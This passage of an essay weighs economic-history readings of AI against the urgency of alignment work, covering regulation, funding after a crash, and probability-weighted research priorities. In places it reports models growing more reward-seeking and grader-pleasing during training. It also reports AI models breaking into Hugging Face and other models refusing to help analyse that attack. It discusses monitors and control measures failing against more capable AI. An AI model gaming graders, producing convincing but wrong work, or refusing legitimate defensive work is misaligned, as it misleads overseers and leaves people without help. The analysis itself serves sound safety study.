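|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model's honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn a reward. On 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. These models were unfinished, and OpenAI's safety training might have reduced the effect. But such training may teach a model what graders want to see without changing its aims.

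This experiment does not depend on AI's place in economic history. Even if Colin is right that AI only makes a mature technology more efficient, developers will probably keep using reinforcement learning because it works. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking, since guessing what the grader wants scores well on many different tasks.

Extra time may not make alignment easier either. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that today's models may be unusually safe because they learn first from human writing and so understand human values well. Later models that relied less on human text could be harder to align.

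### What has time to work under slow diffusion

The historical readings matter for choosing what to work on. If adoption takes decades, governments have time to build institutions, courts to settle who pays for harm, and industries to agree on standards. Many of these measures take years to show results.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should focus on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They think AI's risks are too hard to identify before release for precautionary rules to work well. Liability, which makes companies pay after harm occurs, suits AI better. But victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

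Kapoor and Narayanan take internet security as their model. Early worms spread through networks and caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and releasing fixes more quickly. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their weaknesses before attackers with AI do. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for resilience, on the grounds that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

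Clear rules can also speed up adoption. The rules for small drones in the United States were uncertain until the Federal Aviation Administration set requirements in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly.

Perez also wants new institutions, but she reaches the opposite conclusion about urgency from the simple inference. She thinks the turning point, the time to create them, has already come, and calls changing today's financial and political setting "the most urgent task of our time". Her 2024 essay does not discuss alignment, but its argument is relevant because a company whose investors want quick returns has less reason to delay a release for safety work.

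The new-paradigm reading could mislead governments the most. If AI began a new surge in 2020 and governments waited for the crash before writing the main rules, as they did in Perez's earlier cases, the rules would come in the 2040s or later. By then, AI might be far too capable for the rules to correct.

Even if the pattern holds, correcting problems after they appear depends on someone noticing them quickly. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April 2026, and neither the company nor the victim knew about it until the summer. In early December the European Union was still assessing the two developers' replies to its questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

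Eight months is fairly quick for a regulator. But if the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 89 days, as METR estimated, it would grow about sixfold in that time. If it doubled every seven months, as in METR's older trend, it would roughly double. An institution that responds after eight months could probably keep up with the older trend, but not easily with the newer one.

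### What must work before AI automates research

On the break-in-pattern reading, developers cannot count on correcting their mistakes later. Once AI does most AI research, it could become far more capable than the people checking it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* therefore rejects the idea that society should put off preparing for risks that are not yet immediate.

Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment, such as limiting AI's access to important systems, can manage much of the risk. In the joint essay, the AI Futures Project's members agree for weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Developers would then depend on the system's own aims, which is why the group puts so much weight on alignment.

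Forethought gives another reason that speed matters. Many safety methods use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger, untrusted one. Suppose it takes six months to test a model well enough to trust it as a monitor. If abilities double every year, the newest model will be about 1.4 times as capable as its monitor, but if they double every two months, it will be eight times as capable.

Developers could also use AI to speed up alignment research, but reward-seeking makes that riskier. People would have to judge the results, and a reward-seeking model has an incentive to produce work that looks convincing, whether or not it is right. Researchers would need a reliable way to detect this before handing over the work.

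On this view, research that will take many years can still help. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could complete unfinished lines of work. Without such starting points, people would have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what to study. This is a good reason to write down unfinished ideas clearly, although it assumes that the AI systems will pursue them honestly.

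The two sets of priorities overlap a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help no matter what AI turns out to be. They and the AI Futures Project's members also both support independent audits, more technical expertise in government, and keeping today's AI from controlling critical systems.

The two views conflict over access to powerful models. If AI is a normal technology, releasing models openly gives defenders everywhere the same tools as attackers and avoids dependence on a few companies. If AI is close to superintelligence, an open release means a dangerous system cannot be recalled. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that openness and competition could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing both cautiously and being ready to change course.

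Restrictions can do harm even when the danger is real. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused because of their safety restrictions. Michigan Public reports that Hugging Face defended itself with a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead.

### Safety work after a crash

A crash in AI shares could cut safety funding and slow AI development at the same time. Many donors who fund independent safety research have wealth tied to technology companies, and AI developers' safety teams draw on the same budgets as the rest of their companies.

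The net effect of a crash depends on whether it reduces safety funding more than it slows AI progress. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on safety research and dangerous AI is six years away, so researchers have $600 million to spend before it arrives. If a crash halves the budget and delays dangerous AI by two years, they have $400 million. The delay would have to be six years to make up the loss. The extra time could still help in other ways, because some research has to wait for earlier results, and two more years of watching real systems might teach researchers something that a larger budget could not.

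In the closest precedent for an AI crash, safety research lost funding just as AI development sped up. FTX, a crypto exchange whose founders had funded AI safety research through a charity, collapsed in November 2022, and safety organisations found it harder to raise money the following year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, even though Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value that year. One case is weak evidence, and FTX failed through fraud as well as falling prices. A crash caused by weak AI revenue would probably reduce spending on chips much more than the 2022 downturn did.

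The political effects of a crash could last longer. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects core investment in AI to survive a crash but worries about the policy debate. Many experts gained influence by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than others expected. If officials concluded that AI had been a bubble, they might stop listening to these experts, even though a fall in share prices is little evidence of how capable the models are.

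Perez's history offers a more hopeful possibility, because major reforms followed the crash of 1929, though not the one in 2008. Advocates of AI regulation would have a better chance of success if they had detailed proposals ready before a crash.

A crash might also change which developers matter. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) considers how a crash could accelerate China's rise. Forethought thinks a strong safety research community in China would take a long time to build and matter most if advanced AI arrives later. Starting to build one early is a reasonable hedge against an American crash.

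### Weighing the three readings

Deciding how urgent alignment is does not require choosing one reading first. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, "critical AI" means a system that could cause irreversible harm on a very large scale if misaligned.

| Reading | Probability that it is right | Chance of critical AI within five years if it is | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
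| Late-phase | 50% | 10% | 5.0 points |
| New-paradigm | 30% | 25% | 7.5 points |
| Break-in-pattern | 20% | 70% | 14.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 26.5 points |

The chance of critical AI within five years is 26.5 per cent, and over half of it comes from the least likely reading. Someone who thought the late-phase reading most likely and planned as if it were certain would use 10 per cent instead. Even if better historical evidence changed the probabilities of the three readings to 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the total would still be about 15 per cent.

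The example does not show that everyone should work on short-term projects. Suppose one project takes two years and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if critical AI comes within five years, or by 0.2 points if it comes later. Another project, such as founding a new research field, takes more than five years and lowers the risk by 1 point, but only if critical AI comes later.

- The quick project is worth 0.265 × 1 + 0.735 × 0.2, or about 0.41 points.
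- The slow project is worth 0.735 × 1, or about 0.74 points.

The quick project would be the better choice only if it were more than twice as effective in the early case. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much more the same effort achieves if critical AI comes soon.

A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier estimates that 15 per cent of the most important decisions about AI will fall before 2029 and 40 per cent after 2036. It then counts work aimed at the years before 2029 three times as heavily as work aimed at 2029–2036, because few people are working on the problem now and the companies and methods are known. Work aimed at the years after 2036 counts a third as much as work aimed at the middle period. After these adjustments, the years before 2029 receive 44 per cent of the weight and the years after 2036 receive 13 per cent. The post adapts its multipliers from a survey that asked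 a slightly different question, and says they could be totally wrong.

Forethought is less sure that early scenarios deserve so much extra weight. It recommends that experienced researchers focus on them if they can start immediately, but that donors focus more on the mid-2030s. Money is hard to spend well within a year or two because there is no time to train new people or set up organisations.

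In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) also recommends planning for a wide range of dates. Ord gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect would keep about 80 per cent of its expected value. On the invented figures above, it would keep about 74 per cent.

### Objections to the calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of reasoning for public policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. There is no comparable record or precise model for AI catastrophe, so the probabilities are personal judgements that vary enormously between forecasters. They also think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

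This is a strong objection to using 26.5 per cent to justify a licensing law. It is a weaker objection to using rough probabilities to divide a research budget, which requires some judgement about likelihood. Even the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, which should remain useful if their assumptions fail, require someone to decide which failures are worth preparing for.

The example also assumes that the historical readings are strong evidence about when critical AI will arrive. If they mainly concern the economy, the chances in the third column should be closer together. If the chances were the same in every row, the argument about economic history would not affect the total.

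Work aimed at an early date can also be wasted or do harm. Researchers may tailor their methods to a kind of AI that developers soon abandon, and students may skip training that would have made them more useful later. Ord warns against compromising one's values to please the companies and politicians who hold power now. Public warnings that name a year can discredit the whole field when the year passes without the predicted event, even if the forecaster gave that date only modest odds. Limits on who may build AI can leave society dependent on a few models that share weaknesses.

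One reader replied to Ord that work for short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, but that work for long timelines is less likely to remain useful if AI arrives sooner. The first claim is plausible for a test that detects reward-seeking, which developers could use under any of the three readings. It is less plausible for emergency restrictions, which could entrench today's leading companies and be hard to repeal.
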